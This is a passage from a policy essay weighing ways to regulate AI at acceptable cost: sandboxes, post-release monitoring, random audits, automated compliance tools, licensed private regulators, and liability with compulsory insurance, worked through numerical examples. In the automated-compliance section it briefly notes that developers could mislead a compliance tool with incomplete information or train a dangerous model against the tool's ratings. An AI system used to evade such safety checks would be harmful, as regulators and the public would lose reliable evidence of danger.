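We still have little evidence on whether AI sandboxes deliver these benefits. Counting the participants that later launch a product or raise money doesn't show whether the sandbox helped them, because regulators probably admit the more promising companies. A better study would compare companies that barely got in with companies that barely missed out, and would count complaints and injuries as well as launches. Sandboxes are also hard to expand. If one official can supervise five companies, a scheme for 1,000 developers needs 200 officials. Developers that don't get a place must pay the full fee while admitted rivals get a head start.

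Monitoring after release can cover many more systems, because no one has to wait for a place. The coronary stent study suggested that good monitoring could be worth more than longer trials, at least if the monitoring cost nothing extra. For hiring programs, the law could require employers to keep records of applicants and report the results every few months.

But results at a small employer can be misleading. Suppose a fair program gives every applicant a 50% chance of an interview. With only 20 male and 20 female applicants, the impact ratio for women would fall below 0.8 about 23% of the time by luck alone. Gillis and colleagues similarly warn that a regulator that looks only at results may punish lenders for bad luck. They suggest testing a program's rules before it is deployed, where that isn't too expensive. A regulator can also combine the records of many employers that use the same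 program, then investigate the vendor if a pattern appears.

### Random audits

A regulator can lower the cost further by auditing a random sample of developers. If it picks one in ten each year, a $300,000 audit costs each developer an average of $30,000 a year. The specialised program would stay on sale, because its developer could expect to earn $220,000 a year after audit costs.

Random audits work mainly by deterrence. If developers do nothing until an auditor arrives, auditing one in ten prevents an average of $7,500 of harm per developer in the first year, far less than the audits cost. But if the chance of an audit leads every developer to make the repair itself, at $20,000 each, society avoids $75,000 of harm per developer for $50,000 in audits and repairs, a gain of $25,000.

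A developer will make the repair only if it expects to lose more than $20,000 by skipping it. With a one-in-ten chance of an audit and an 80% chance that the auditor finds the problem, the developer has an 8% chance of being caught, so the fine must exceed $250,000, the firm's entire yearly profit. If the regulator audits only one developer in 20, the fine must exceed $500,000, which the firm may not be able to pay. Cheap random audits therefore suit companies that could pay a large fine. For small developers, a temporary ban on sales might deter more, though it also takes the product away from its users.

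Random selection also makes the audits more informative. If auditors examine only developers that volunteer or attract complaints, the regulator can't tell how common the problem is among the rest. A random sample lets the regulator estimate this, and it can use the estimate to decide whether full audits are worthwhile.

### Automated compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier think AI could do much of the work of complying with AI laws. An AI agent could try to break another system's safeguards, run safety tests, watch for incidents, write the required reports and track changes in the law. They say they generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but agree that cheaper compliance would make the choice less painful.

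They propose an "automatability trigger", which would delay some laws until software can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. Their example is a law restricting the export of models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would apply one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a tool could identify such models with no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives, for no more than $10,000 per model. The tool would also have to be available to all regulated companies on fair terms and produce a summary that people can check. The figures are placeholders, but a law written this way could cap the cost for every developer, whereas an exemption protects only those below a threshold.

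If the test costs $10,000 and the repair costs $20,000, auditing the specialised program would raise welfare by $45,000, provided the tool finds as much as a human auditor would. Removing only 20% of the harm would be enough for the audit to break even.

If dangerous models are rare, most of the models the tool flags would be false alarms, as with human auditors. But if it flagged 15 of 1,000 models, experts could examine those 15 for much less than it would cost to test all 1,000 by hand, so the tool works better as a first check than as the final decision.

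O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that some tasks will be hard to automate. Software can't guard a data centre, replace tests that depend on human participants, or shorten a legally required six-month wait. Developers could also cause a wrong verdict by giving the tool incomplete information. And someone who wanted to build a dangerous biological model could train it by rewarding it each time the tool rated it more dangerous.

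The evidence that automated compliance works today is weak. Compliance professionals report that AI helps them, and many companies sell AI compliance tools, but O'Keefe and Frazier advise scepticism about the sellers' claims. Time saved on paperwork is also not evidence of harm prevented, because a tool that fills in a flawed form more quickly lowers C without changing S. Researchers could test these tools by planting known faults in a set of systems and comparing how many the tools and human auditors find.

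Waiting for automation makes sense only if the audit isn't worth its present cost. In the frontier example, audits cost $100 million a year and prevented $1 billion of expected harm. Delaying them for two years would save $200 million but allow $2 billion of expected harm, even if the audits then became free. Waiting does make sense for the specialised program, because a law that applied immediately would drive it off the market. Making a law wait for automation therefore suits rules for small developers of everyday systems better than rules meant to prevent catastrophes, although O'Keefe and Frazier's own example concerns a catastrophic risk.

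### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes letting private companies develop cheaper ways to regulate AI. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and license several private regulators that can achieve it. Every developer, including Clark's employer, Anthropic, would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which, so the regulators would compete on price and convenience. The government would check their work, for example by examining random samples of a bank's transactions, and could suspend or revoke their licences.

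Competition among private regulators could lower audit fees and encourage investment in better tests. At a fee of $240,000, the specialised program would stay on sale, but the law would still reduce welfare unless the fee fell below $75,000. Each country could keep its own standards and license any private regulator that meets them, so a developer could enter several markets by satisfying one regulator instead of repeating the work in each country. A government might also have to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

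Private regulators could win clients by being lenient. Suppose a regulator earns $300,000 from each of 20 clients and could attract five more by overlooking problems. Over a single year, leniency is profitable unless the government has at least a 20% chance of catching the regulator and revoking its licence. Hadfield and Clark give two examples of what happens when governments don't check closely enough: the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft before its fatal crashes.

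Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that competition between private regulators needs enough customers. Thousands of companies that develop or use hiring software could support several regulators, but five frontier developers probably couldn't. Hadfield and Clark nevertheless use tests for biological weapons risk in frontier models as an example. They suggest that an expert group could license the first testing companies under a general standard and make it more specific as the science improves. Public auditors may be more practical for frontier models, at least until more organisations can do the testing.

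### Liability and insurance

If a developer has to pay for all the harm its product does, it has a reason to make the product safer even without an audit. The specialised program's developer would make the $20,000 repair to avoid $75,000 in damages, and would pay another $75,000 for the harm that remained. It would still earn $155,000 a year and stay in the market. Net welfare would rise to $755,000, not counting legal costs, which is the highest of any design in the example because society pays for a repair but not an inspection. The developer can also choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, which a detailed rule may not allow.

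The result depends on victims discovering the harm, proving who caused it and suing. If they recover only a tenth of their losses, the $20,000 repair saves the developer just $7,500 in damages. Victims would have to recover more than about 27% for the repair to be worth it to the developer. Rejected applicants rarely know that a program scored them, so liability alone is a poor solution for hiring. An audit could help by giving them evidence, but a law that treated a passed audit as proof of reasonable care would block claims that might have revealed what the auditor missed.

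Liability also fails when a firm can't pay. Suppose a developer with $2 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. A precaution costing $1 million a year would halve that chance and prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so the precaution would reduce its expected annual payment only from $20,000 to $10,000. It would be spending $1 million to save $10,000. A developer would need about $200 million in assets before the threat of a lawsuit justified the precaution. Many frontier developers own more than that, but they couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

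Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 billion would charge at least $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it, so the developer would gain by spending the $1 million. The insurer would want to inspect the developer before giving the discount, so insurance brings back a kind of audit, by a company that loses money if it misses a danger. The small developer in the example probably couldn't afford even the lower premium and would leave the market. Its exit would benefit society unless its product was worth more than the $6 million a year in remaining expected harm and precautions.

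In practice, insurers limit how much they will pay. If the policy covers only $100 million, the precaution lowers the fair premium by $500,000, and the developer again has no reason to spend $1 million on it. Insurers also have no long record of AI disasters to use in calculating premiums. O'Keefe and Frazier cite Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue from experience with cybersecurity that liability and insurance will not be enough to make AI safe.
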